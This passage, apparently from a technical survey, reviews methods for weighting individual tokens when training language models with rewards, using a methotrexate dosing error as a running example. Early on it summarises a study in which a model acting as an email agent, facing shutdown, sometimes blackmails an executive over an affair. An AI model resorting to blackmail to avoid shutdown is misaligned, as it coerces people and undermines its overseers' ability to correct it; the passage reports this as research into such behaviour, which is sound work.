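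A token's measured effect depends on which model continues the text, just as step labels from rollouts do. For training, developers can choose that model, and *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that it should differ from the model being trained but not be very weak. Stakes, however, should depend on the people or systems that will use the text, and those users may not resemble either model.

The choice of replacement text also matters. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a test in which a model works as an email agent at a fictional company. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, but sentences with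 a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

They conclude that handwritten edits can understate the influence of reasoning, because a model may ignore or override text that it wouldn't have written. This is a good reason to use the model's own alternatives when studying how it reasons. But some dangerous replacements are rare in the model's own output. If a model writes the wrong word in place of "week" 5 times in 1,000, then 100 new samples have a 61 percent chance of containing no error. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of "day" therefore has to insert it.

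### Corrected mistakes and duplicate causes

If a model usually corrects a wrong number later, the error hardly changes the chance of success. As with repaired errors in rollout labels, the measured effect understates the stakes if a person acts on the number before the model corrects it.

Removing an important idea can also seem to have little effect, because the model may restate it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever the idea returns, and count how many interventions it takes to keep it out. They also compare outcomes when the idea never returns with outcomes when the original sentence stays.

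In four models, sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four interventions. Removing them barely affected the decision to blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more influence. The weak effect of the self-preservation sentences is informative because one might expect self-preservation to drive the behaviour, though the researchers don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part. The stronger effect of the planning sentences is less surprising, since a run with no mention of a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail.

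Duplicate causes are harder to deal with. If a solution derives the answer in two independent ways, changing either derivation alone has no effect, and both appear unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle this. In medical directions, "once a week" and "every Monday" could protect the patient in the same way. Each phrase has lower stakes because the other is there, but a training method that weighted both near zero would put almost no weight on the dosing schedule.

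One response is to remove several steps. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from correct math solutions one at a time, keeping each deletion if the model could still reliably reach the answer from what remained. When they used signals inside the model to decide the order, an average of 18 to 31 percent of the steps remained, depending on the model and the test, compared with 31 to 43 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro decided it. This gap suggests that many solutions contain several sufficient sets of steps, since the order should make little difference if each had only one, and that whether a step seems essential therefore depends on which others are already gone.

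### From influence to harm

The chance of a correct answer treats all wrong answers alike. For the methotrexate prescription, "day" and "month" would both count as failures, although "day" had an expected harm of 40 and "month" 10. Researchers can fix this by measuring a different outcome, as Macar and colleagues did when they sorted the email agent's responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. In principle, the outcome could be a full estimate of harm, and the experiment would measure stakes directly.

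Someone still has to supply that estimate, because rollouts produce more text and don't show what happens to patients. The problem is greatest near the end of an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a reasoning model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and later steps leave its probability unchanged. The words that state the answer may therefore have almost no measured effect, though they are the ones the reader acts on.

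"Week" is the last word of the prescription, so the model has nothing left to generate after it. That reduces the experiment to comparing a sentence that ends in "week" with one that ends in "day", and only someone who knows the drug can make that comparison.

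## The case for reading importance from the model's own signals

Measuring each token's effect with rollouts requires generating a lot of new text. But by the time a model finishes an answer, it has already computed a probability for every token it could have written at each position. One more pass through the network with a different prompt shows how those probabilities change. One backward pass, which training already uses, shows how strongly a score depends on each token.

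These signals take almost no extra compute and need no annotators. They work in any language or subject, and developers can recalculate them at every training step so that the weights stay current as the model changes.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the model's own signals to help, because training can change the model most easily where it is unsure. In REINFORCE, the update to the raw score behind a token's probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.999, a reward or penalty hardly changes that score, but at 0.5 the update is 500 times as large.

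### Entropy and the forks in an answer

Token entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities, is:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and 2.30 if it splits it evenly among ten. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model writes at that position, so an unlikely token at a low-entropy position gets the same low value as the expected token would.

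Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American math competition. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent had entropy above 0.672. Words that connect or redirect the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", had some of the highest average entropy. Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

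The researchers call the uncertain positions forks, because the reasoning can continue in different directions from there. They tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, separately for forks and for other tokens. Lowering the temperature at forks reduced accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it did more damage at the other tokens, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

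They then trained three models on math problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One version of the training used every token. The other used only the 20 percent with the highest entropy in each batch, which amounts to giving those tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens | AIME 2025: top 20% | Six tests: all tokens | Six tests: top 20% |
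|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |

The two larger models improved considerably, while the smallest did about equally well either way. When the researchers trained the 8B model on the other 80 percent of tokens, it did much worse, even though it had four times as many tokens to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncertain tokens produce nearly all the improvement, perhaps because they keep the model trying different approaches.

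Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The 14B model's average answer grew from 4,752 to 7,628 tokens with the selective training, and extra reasoning often helps on hard problems. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the 8B model's answers also grew by more than a third, yet it gained very little.

### Random tokens as a control

The results above don't show whether a random 20 percent of tokens would have worked as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. Training on a random 20 percent scored 42.60, compared with 43.55 for training on every token. Many token updates evidently carry the same information, so a small subset can do well even when it is chosen at random.

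*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares high-entropy tokens with random tokens on text-only math problems and on problems that include an image. The table shows its averages over three training runs, along with a similar comparison from *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*.

| Comparison | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: text, four math tests | 34.4 | 34.4 | 33.7 |
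| Jin and colleagues: text, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Jin and colleagues: images, five tests | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

Only the second row shows a clear advantage for entropy. The first row uses the same 8B model for which Wang and colleagues found a near-tie, and the results behind its average vary widely by benchmark. High-entropy tokens gave the best of the three results on MATH, at 74.4 percent, but by far the worst on AIME, at 1.8 percent compared with 8.1 percent for random tokens. One would expect the opposite if forks mattered most on the hardest problems.

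With images, entropy selection beat random selection by only 0.2 points, which is less than the difference between its best and worst runs. It also did slightly worse than training on all tokens. To find out why, Jin and colleagues had the model process the same answer twice, once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, and recorded where its predictions changed most. The 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy missed 41 percent of the most image-sensitive tokens.

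Random selection would have missed about 80 percent of them, so entropy is still related to what the image contributes. But a clear image often rules out alternatives. If a diagram shows a 40-degree angle, the model becomes confident when it writes "40", and entropy falls just where the answer depends on reading the diagram correctly.

Images may not be the only cause, since the text experiment used 54,400 training problems and allowed answers of up to 10,240 tokens, while the image experiment used 2,100 problems and a limit of 2,048. Better evidence comes from a new score that multiplies each token's image sensitivity by its entropy. On seven tests, training on the tokens with the highest scores gave an average of 58.8, compared with 57.1 for all tokens and 56.5 for entropy selection. Leaving entropy out of the score lowered performance by 0.9 points, while leaving out either of the two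 measures of image sensitivity lowered it by about 2.7.

### Gradient attribution

Instead of asking how unsure the model was, gradient methods estimate how much a score would change if a token were missing. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with a reward model that reads an answer and returns a score, R. They define a token's importance as the drop in the score when a padding token, which carries no meaning, takes its place:

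Iₜ = R(answer) − R(answer with token t replaced)

An exact calculation requires a separate run of the reward model for every token. The shortcut relies on the fact that a network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. A single backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each of these numbers, for all the tokens at once. Multiplying the rates by the difference between the token's embedding, eₜ, and the padding token's, e₀, gives an estimate:

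Iₜ ≈ ∇ₜR · (eₜ − e₀)

This is like predicting how far a road will drop over the next kilometre from its slope at the start. The prediction is good if the slope stays the same, but poor if the road starts flat and then falls steeply.

Gradients can underestimate a token's importance when the reward model is confident. Suppose the model adds up the evidence for an answer and passes the total through a logistic function. A total of 6 gives a score of 0.998. If one token contributes 8 to that total, replacing it with a padding token lowers the score to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.02. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging gradients at several points between the token and the padding token, but it needs more passes through the model.

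Wu and colleagues turn the estimates into rewards with a softmax:

rewardₜ = R + ω · R · exp(Iₜ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)

The constant ω sets the weight of the estimates. Every token also receives the full score R, which limits the damage from noisy estimates. Training then adds a multiple of this reward to the usual GRPO advantage.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using gradient attribution to reward individual tokens raised the average on five math tests from 45.6 to 51.9. But that comparison combines two changes, because the improved version also learned from a process reward model's judgment, while the ordinary version learned only from final answers. A fairer comparison is with two other methods that reward individual tokens, both using log ratios like those in DPO. On six math and programming tests, those methods averaged 36.0 and 38.4, and gradient attribution averaged 40.7.

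Importance scores can also weight a preference loss. In DPO, the obvious place for a weight is in front of each token's log ratio:

r(answer) = Σₜ wₜ · β · log( pₜ / pₜ⁰ )

Early in training, a weight of 2 on "week" doubles the push towards that word. In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive token weights from gradient attribution combined with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped curve that makes the weights less sensitive to noise. They also add a second loss that pulls the model's output towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. They report higher accuracy and more varied answers than with ordinary DPO.

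### Replaying an answer with one fact removed

A third kind of signal shows which tokens depend on a particular piece of information. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it when several programs check the same answer. In one task, a model turns a question into a database query, and three programs check whether the answer has the right format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result.

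Each verifier relies on the required format, the database's error message, or a correct query. The method, called MRTPO, adds all three to the prompt and runs the model over the answer it has already written, recording the next-token probabilities at each position. It then repeats this with one of them left out. The model writes nothing new, so each run takes a single forward pass.

The relevance of token t to the missing piece is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, pₜ and pₜ′:

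qₜ = √( JS(pₜ, pₜ′) / ln 2 )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and ln 2 when they have no token in common, so q runs from 0 to 1. The token's weight for that verifier's reward is

wₜ = (1 − β) + β · qₜ / q̄

where q̄ is the average relevance in the answer and β is 0.5 in the main experiments. The weights average 1, and no token gets less than half the normal weight.

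In one example, a query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. The error message changes the model's predictions mostly at that word. Suppose "telefone" has a relevance of 0.6 and the other 49 tokens have 0.05 each. The average is 0.061, so "telefone" gets a weight of 5.4 and every other token gets 0.9. "Telefone" therefore receives about six times as much of the penalty as any other token.

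The baseline was GDPO, which calculates the same advantage for each verifier but spreads it evenly over the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from 71.6 to 73.2 percent. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, accuracy fell to 71.0 percent. Shuffling keeps the weights just as uneven, so the drop is good evidence that their positions matter. The replays made each training step 10 to 20 percent longer.

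Zhai and colleagues also checked where the weights fall when a prompt lists several requirements. For requirements that the answer satisfied, about 30 percent of the total relevance fell on the words the verifier reads, which made up about a tenth of the answer. For a required closing phrase, about 40 percent fell on words that made up about 4 percent of the answer. Relevance is therefore much more concentrated on these words than an even spread would be, although most of it falls elsewhere.

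When an answer violated a requirement, some of the relevance moved to where the missing text belonged. If an answer lacked its opening quotation mark, for example, the first token stood out. Replay can detect such a gap, unlike the discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens*, because the probabilities at that position include words the model didn't write. This could help catch dropped conditions if someone has written the requirement down.

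### Tests against causal labels

All three signals stand in for the effect that an experiment on the text would measure, so researchers have compared them with such experiments. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice. The model then finished the solution, always picking the most probable token. If the final answer became wrong, they labelled the original token causal.

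They used these labels to test entropy and two scores of their own, both measuring how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shift. The first, OAR-P, replaces each token with padding and measures the shift directly. The second, OAR-G, needs one backward pass. It first adds a little random noise to the embeddings, because the shift is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and every gradient there would be zero.

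The researchers ranked the tokens in 500 solutions by each score and counted the causal tokens near the top. At every cutoff they tried, both OAR scores placed substantially more causal tokens there than entropy did, and OAR-P placed the most.

OAR-P had an advantage, since its score and the label both come from replacing a token and watching the final answer. But the result also shows a weakness of entropy, because the label doesn't depend on how likely the replacement was. A model may give 56 almost all the probability when computing 7 × 8, yet writing 54 would still ruin the solution. In this respect the label resembles stakes, which also concern the effect of an error once it has happened.

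The table shows the results of using the scores as token weights in GRPO. The figures are averages of eight scores on five math tests.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| OAR-G (one backward pass) | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| OAR-P (padding in place of each token) | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Entropy weights did better than random weights, which supports using entropy as a rough guide, but they achieved only half of OAR-P's gain over equal weights with the first model and about a quarter with the second. OAR-G performed nearly as well as OAR-P, and training with it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary GRPO, compared with 4.2 times for OAR-P.

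Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, combine entropy with a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model:

dₜ = 1 − Σᵥ √( pₜ(v) · pₜ⁰(v) )

scoreₜ = dₜ · Hₜ / log V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so dividing entropy by log V puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In successful answers, a token gets a high weight if the model had high entropy at that position and its predictions differed from the reference model's.

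Altering the 5 percent of tokens with the highest weights lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5 percent. This shows that the selected tokens matter, but not how much entropy contributes, because the test had no group chosen by entropy alone. A training comparison on AIME 2024 tested entropy and deviation from the reference model separately. Equal and random weights both gave 36 percent, entropy gave 39, deviation gave 40, and the combination gave 43.

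Zhang and colleagues also compared the score with labels for pivotal tokens from a language model and from experiments on the text. About 15 percent of all tokens were pivotal, compared with 72 percent of the top-scoring tenth. By those figures, the top tenth contained about 48 percent of the pivotal tokens, but the paper reports a recall of 69 percent, so they may have calculated recall over more than the top tenth.

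The TIDE paper's most useful result for safety is about tokens where the model had moved far from the reference model. When the model was confident, 67 percent of these tokens were errors, compared with 23 percent when it was unsure. In one solution, the model confidently wrote that 37 is divisible by 4, with an entropy of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. TIDE gives such tokens a low weight so that a correct final answer doesn't reinforce them.

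However, TIDE also multiplies by entropy when the final answer is wrong, so a confident mistake receives one of the smallest shares of the blame, even if it caused the failure. The researchers did not test this part of the method separately.

### Large shifts on "Wait" and "But"

A likelihood shift can also be large for reasons that have little to do with the answer. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, took 400 solutions to 100 math problems and recalculated the probability of every token after adding a verdict to the prompt. One verdict called the solution correct and brilliant, and the other called it wrong and terrible. The shift is

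zₜ = log p(tokenₜ | verdict, prefix) − log p(tokenₜ | prefix)

Between 91 and 96 percent of the tokens that moved noticeably under both verdicts moved in the same direction, even though the verdicts were opposite. If these shifts revealed which tokens were good, the tokens should have moved in opposite directions.

The largest shifts occurred on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", which a writer can easily swap for one another. Among the tokens that hardly shifted, digits and mathematical operators were the most common. This is partly because digits are very common in math solutions, but "Wait" and "Therefore" were not among the most common tokens in that group. In a solution about money or medicine, a signal like this could give more weight to words like "But" than to the amounts.

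The researchers also trained models using the direction of the shifts. They calculated each shift by showing the model the correct answer, and for tokens with large shifts they used the direction to choose whether to reward or penalise the token. This reversed the sign of the advantage for only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, but every version collapsed within about 30 updates and began repeating words such as "the" and "but".

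The paper's method, CSCR, reduces the weight of the sensitive tokens by up to 20 percent. It raised the average on five math tests from 49.0 with GRPO to 53.7 for a small Qwen model, and from 71.2 to 73.3 for a larger one. But increasing the weights of the same tokens by up to 20 percent also beat GRPO, though by less, so the benefit can't come only from having identified the less important tokens. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was 50 percent or more.

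These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, whose method trains on words like "wait" and ignores most digits. Perhaps the words matter for exploration even though their exact form doesn't. Whether the model writes "Wait" or "But", it may go back and check its work. Entropy is high whenever several words are plausible, even if they all lead to the same result.

MRTPO also uses shifts, but it gives sensitive tokens more weight, while CSCR gives them less. However, MRTPO takes only the size of the shift from the replay, and the verifier determines the direction. It also isolates one specific fact, such as an error message, whereas the verdicts in the CSCR study describe the whole solution. Specific information may not always be enough, since He and colleagues repeated their analysis with correct and incorrect reference solutions and reached the same conclusions. The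 two methods have also succeeded on different tasks. A database query has a few decisive words, while a long math solution has many steps that depend on one another.

### A confident model and a weekly dose

In the sentence "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week", the model gave "week" a probability of 0.995. If the rest is divided between "day" and "month" as in the earlier example, the entropy is 0.03. If the model gave "Take" and "Use" a probability of 0.5 each at the start, the entropy there is 0.69. With the cut-off of 0.672 from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, training would include "Take", which has stakes of 0, and skip "week", which has stakes of 36.

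A rule that favours high-entropy tokens would skip the last word even when the model writes "day", because the entropy at a position is the same whichever word the model picks. Training would then not penalise the word that caused the mistake, even if the reward reflected it. Favouring low entropy instead wouldn't help, because harmless words like "of" are just as predictable.

Replay has a similar weakness. If the model has already learned that methotrexate is taken weekly, adding a note saying so hardly changes its prediction, so "week" gets little more than the minimum weight. For a new drug that wasn't in the model's training data, a similar note would change the prediction a lot, and replay would give "week" a high weight. Gradient attribution could pick out "week" in either case, but only if the reward model has learned that daily doses are dangerous and isn't so confident that its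 gradient vanishes.

Supporters of these signals could reply that a model that is right 995 times in 1,000 has little left to learn about "week", which is also why the token's advantage was small. This is a fair defence of using entropy to make training efficient, as long as the model's confidence is justified. But a model that had learned the wrong schedule and gave "day" a probability of 0.97 would have an entropy of only 0.13 at that position, so training on the most uncertain tokens would also fail to correct that error.

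## The case for treating every token alike

Any rule for choosing tokens can miss a dangerous one. The sixth view is that developers should give every token the same weight, put the effort saved by not choosing into more answers and better checks of the results, and rely on training for the rest.

One argument for treating every token alike is that training on whole answers already finds the tokens that matter. The other is that harm often isn't located in particular tokens, so any selection of tokens would miss it.

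### How GRPO separates tokens

In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, which together form a group. The advantage of answer i depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a group has two answers about methotrexate that are identical except for the last word. The one ending in "week" gets a reward of 1 and the one ending in "day" gets 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The words up to "once a" appear in both answers, so training pushes their probabilities up and down by equal amounts that cancel. Only the pushes on "week" and "day" remain, even though no step identifies the decisive word.

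Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that whenever several answers start with the same tokens, GRPO in effect treats those tokens as a step and rewards it with the average reward of those answers. This average is the same soft estimate that other researchers get from rollouts, but GRPO gets it without generating extra text. The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the loss, however long its answer is, and that training makes one update per batch.

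Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems to see how often answers overlap. With six answers per group, 99.8 percent of 6,700 groups contained at least two answers that agreed for longer than the rest. With 36 answers per group, all 1,100 groups did. This is a low bar, because one extra token of agreement is enough. Once two answers diverge, even by a synonym, GRPO treats everything after that point as separate. But the shared portion grew considerably during training.

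The hidden steps can also work against a good answer. In one of the paper's examples, the best of six answers shares its first three tokens with two answers that get a reward of 0. The average reward for these three answers is 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so training makes their shared opening less likely, with all three contributing to the decrease. Discouraging an opening that usually leads to poor answers is reasonable, but it also makes the best answer harder to find again.

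Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the step. They trained two small models, each with and without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The table shows average scores on five math tests.

| Model | Drift penalty | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 53.9 | 57.4 |
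| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The remedy weights tokens, so it departs slightly from treating every token alike. But the weights come from counting shared prefixes and require no judgment about which tokens matter.

### Equal credit, unequal updates

Tokens with the same advantage can still receive very different updates. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that updates in GRPO, like those in REINFORCE, shrink as the model's confidence in a token grows. The model is confident in "week", so the probability of that token hardly changes. But if the model writes "day", a dangerous error to which it gave a probability of 0.0045, that token gets almost the full penalty, as long as the reward reflects the error.

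*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that training on results changes few tokens, and traces this to updates that concentrate on low-probability ones. Replacing a small number of tokens reproduced the trained model's accuracy. Giving every token equal credit thus leads to a kind of undesigned selection.

Critics reply that this selection is poor because frequent tokens can outweigh decisive ones. *DelTA* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) describes each update as a contrast between the average direction in which the tokens of good answers would move the model and the same average for bad answers. Formatting and names from the problem are common in both kinds of answer, so they make the two averages more alike and weaken the influence of the rarer tokens that distinguish good answers from bad.

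In the methotrexate example, the subtraction removed what the two averages shared, but it does so fully only if both sides have the same total weight. Suppose a right answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, a wrong answer has 200 tokens and an advantage of −1, and formatting makes up a tenth of the tokens in each. The formatting then gets a total push of 10 − 20 = −10, although it didn't affect the result.

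DelTA compares each token's gradient, the direction in which it would move the model, with the two averages:

score = σ( (d²_other − d²_own) / γ )

Here d_own is the token's distance to its own side's average, d_other is its distance to the other side's average, and γ controls how sharply the score changes. A token equally close to both averages gets 0.5, and one closer to its own side's gets more. The method recalculates the averages with these scores, repeats the process a few times, and turns the final scores into token weights within fixed limits. It sets the weights using only gradients from the model's last layer because full gradients would take too much computation.

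On seven math tests, DelTA beat the strongest competing method by 3.26 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.62 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. In the methotrexate example, DelTA could give "day" a high weight, because that word would appear mainly in bad answers. "Week" might still get a middling weight, because the gradient of such a confident prediction is close to zero.

Rare tokens can cause the opposite problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites findings that rare tokens' large gradients can overshadow the updates for common tokens and make training unstable. Both problems can occur at once, because common tokens outnumber rare ones but each rare token produces a larger update.

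More recent results also favour unequal credit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give more credit to tokens where the model's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. With a 2-billion-parameter model, their method beat GRPO by an average of 6.55 points on six math tests (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). The answers also became two to three times as long, and longer answers tended to score higher. The experiments don't separate the two effects, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than better credit.

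### What results alone can teach

Even if GRPO assigns credit poorly, a better algorithm might learn as much from results as from step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from results is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. A polynomial factor, such as H³, grows far more slowly than an exponential one, such as 2ᴴ.

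They assume that the reward for an answer is the sum of unknown step rewards. The learner has N recorded answers and knows only the totals. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to those totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for any model the developer might want to evaluate:

error in its estimated average reward ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √( C · log(K/δ) / N )

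H is the number of steps, K is the number of candidate functions, and C measures how well the recorded answers cover the new model's behaviour. Developers can therefore fill in the missing rewards for each step and use any training method that needs them.

This is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel within an answer. The proof relies on different answers passing through the same intermediate point. Suppose answers can begin with A or B, reach the same point, and end with C or D. If the learned function gives A 0.5 too much and C 0.5 too little, the total for A–C is right, but the total for A–D is 0.5 too high. With enough answers of each kind, the error can be detected from the totals.

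But, as with DPO's implicit rewards, correct totals don't guarantee that each step gets the right reward. If the function gives every beginning 0.5 too much and every ending 0.5 too little, all the totals are still correct, so the mistake goes unnoticed. This does no harm in training, where only the totals matter, but it would be a problem for a pharmacist who wanted to know which word to check.

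### What "polynomial" can hide

The bound implies that the number of recorded answers may have to grow with the cube of the number of steps, H³, to keep the error constant as answers get longer. If each token is a step, going from a 500-token answer to a 30,000-token one multiplies the length by 60 and the required data by 216,000. This is an upper limit, so training may need far less, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a very large difference.

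The coverage coefficient, C, can hide even more. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new model reaches a situation and takes a given step there to how often the recorded model did. If the new model writes "day" after a certain prefix in 5 percent of its answers and the recorded model did so in 0.5 percent, C is at least 10.

In a board game or a robot's movements, many histories lead to the same situation, which keeps these ratios manageable. But a language model's situation is the entire prefix, and two different prefixes never become the same. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for models that add each token to their context, C is essentially the ratio for whole answers. If a new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each token in an answer, the ratio after 100 tokens is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The comparison still holds, because methods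 that learn from step rewards also depend on C, but both kinds of method may then need an impractical amount of data.

One way around this is to treat prefixes with the same meaning as one situation. Emadi (2026) does this in *The Critical Horizon* and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Good and bad early steps often lead to similar later situations, so each further step blurs the difference between them, and the information a result carries about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them. Emadi says Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem does not apply to this setting, because coverage in this setting worsens exponentially with length.

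Emadi gives the example of a factory that tests 10,000 finished semiconductor wafers. If each production stage preserves at most 85 percent of the signal, the final tests can assess stages up to about 47 back. At that rate, reaching 14 stages further back takes about ten times as many wafers. In text, the signal probably fades faster for some errors than for others. The signal from a wrong dose hardly fades if the model copies the dose into its last line, whereas the effect of a poor choice of method may disappear among many later decisions.

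Whether results are enough depends on what the reward can look like as well as on the length of the answer. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues, studies a learner that collects its own data. With good coverage, learning from results is again nearly as efficient as learning from step rewards. But the paper also constructs problems with only two steps where a learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as d², while a learner with only results needs exponentially many in d. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward.

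### The n/ln n claim

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) quantifies the advantage of step labels. For a chain of n steps, learning from results takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

The claim doesn't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n and so fits within a polynomial factor. The assumptions also differ. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's learner receives total rewards and produces a model that writes answers, and their key condition is coverage. Guo's learner produces a verifier, which judges whether a given chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo's key condition is that two models can have the same distribution of final answers but reason differently. Without this condition, Guo argues, step labels offer at most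 a constant-factor advantage.

On math problems with an average of 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8. The formula n/ln n predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for errors in the step labels. One matching experiment gives the formula only limited support, since other formulas could also give about 5 at this length. The theory also has a gap, because the two error bounds in the theorem differ only by a logarithmic factor, which isn't enough by itself to produce a ratio of n/ln n.

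*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the learner sees the question and the final answer but not the reasoning between them. The number of examples it needs can then grow at almost any rate from constant to linear in the length of the reasoning chain, depending on the kind of model it has to learn. If the learner sees the whole chain, the number doesn't depend on the chain's length. These results concern hidden reasoning, whereas GRPO and process reward models work with steps that are visible but unlabeled.

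A ratio of 5 or even 20 may not justify step labels when a program can check final answers with almost no effort. Step labels could be easier to justify in medicine, where results arrive slowly and are only loosely related to the text. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* identifies this loose link as a condition under which training on results may not teach a model to judge steps. If only about 1 percent of medication errors cause harm, most wrong instructions will seem fine when judged by what happens to the patient.

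### Harm without a location

The second argument for equal treatment is that token weights can't emphasise words the model left out, which would be true even if credit assignment worked perfectly. Suppose a model writes "Take 10 mg of methotrexate" and stops. Every word is correct, but the answer omits "once a week", and a patient who takes other tablets daily may take this one daily too. A low reward for the whole answer can still penalise the omission. Such omissions aren't rare, as the dropped conditions in the air traffic control tests showed.

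Harm can also come from statements that are harmless on their own. "Take four tablets once a week" is correct for 2.5 mg tablets, and "ask for the 10 mg tablets so that you have fewer to swallow" might be reasonable advice for someone else. Together they lead to a weekly dose of 40 mg, above the 30 mg maximum for psoriasis. Suppose the expected harm is 30 with both statements and 1 if either one changes. Each statement then has stakes of −29, and the two scores total −58, although correcting the answer removes only 29 points of harm. Emadi describes a similar problem in manufacturing, where some components can't be tested until the product is complete.

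Defenders of token weights reply that an omission is located where the missing text belongs. In "Take 10 mg of methotrexate.", the full stop is where "once" should be. If an experimenter replaces the full stop with "once" and lets the model continue, the harm falls, so the full stop has high stakes. MRTPO, the replay method described earlier, found some gaps of this kind without generating new text.

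This works less well for a warning that could go in several places. Suppose an answer has five suitable places for a warning, and at each one the model has a 20 percent chance of adding it if it hasn't already. The chance that the answer will include the warning starts at 67 percent. Each time the model passes a place without adding it, the chance falls, to 59, 49, 36, 20 and finally 0 percent. The blame for leaving out the warning is spread over five positions, with the largest share, 20 points, at the last. A method that trains on only the top-scoring token would capture less than a third of the total blame.

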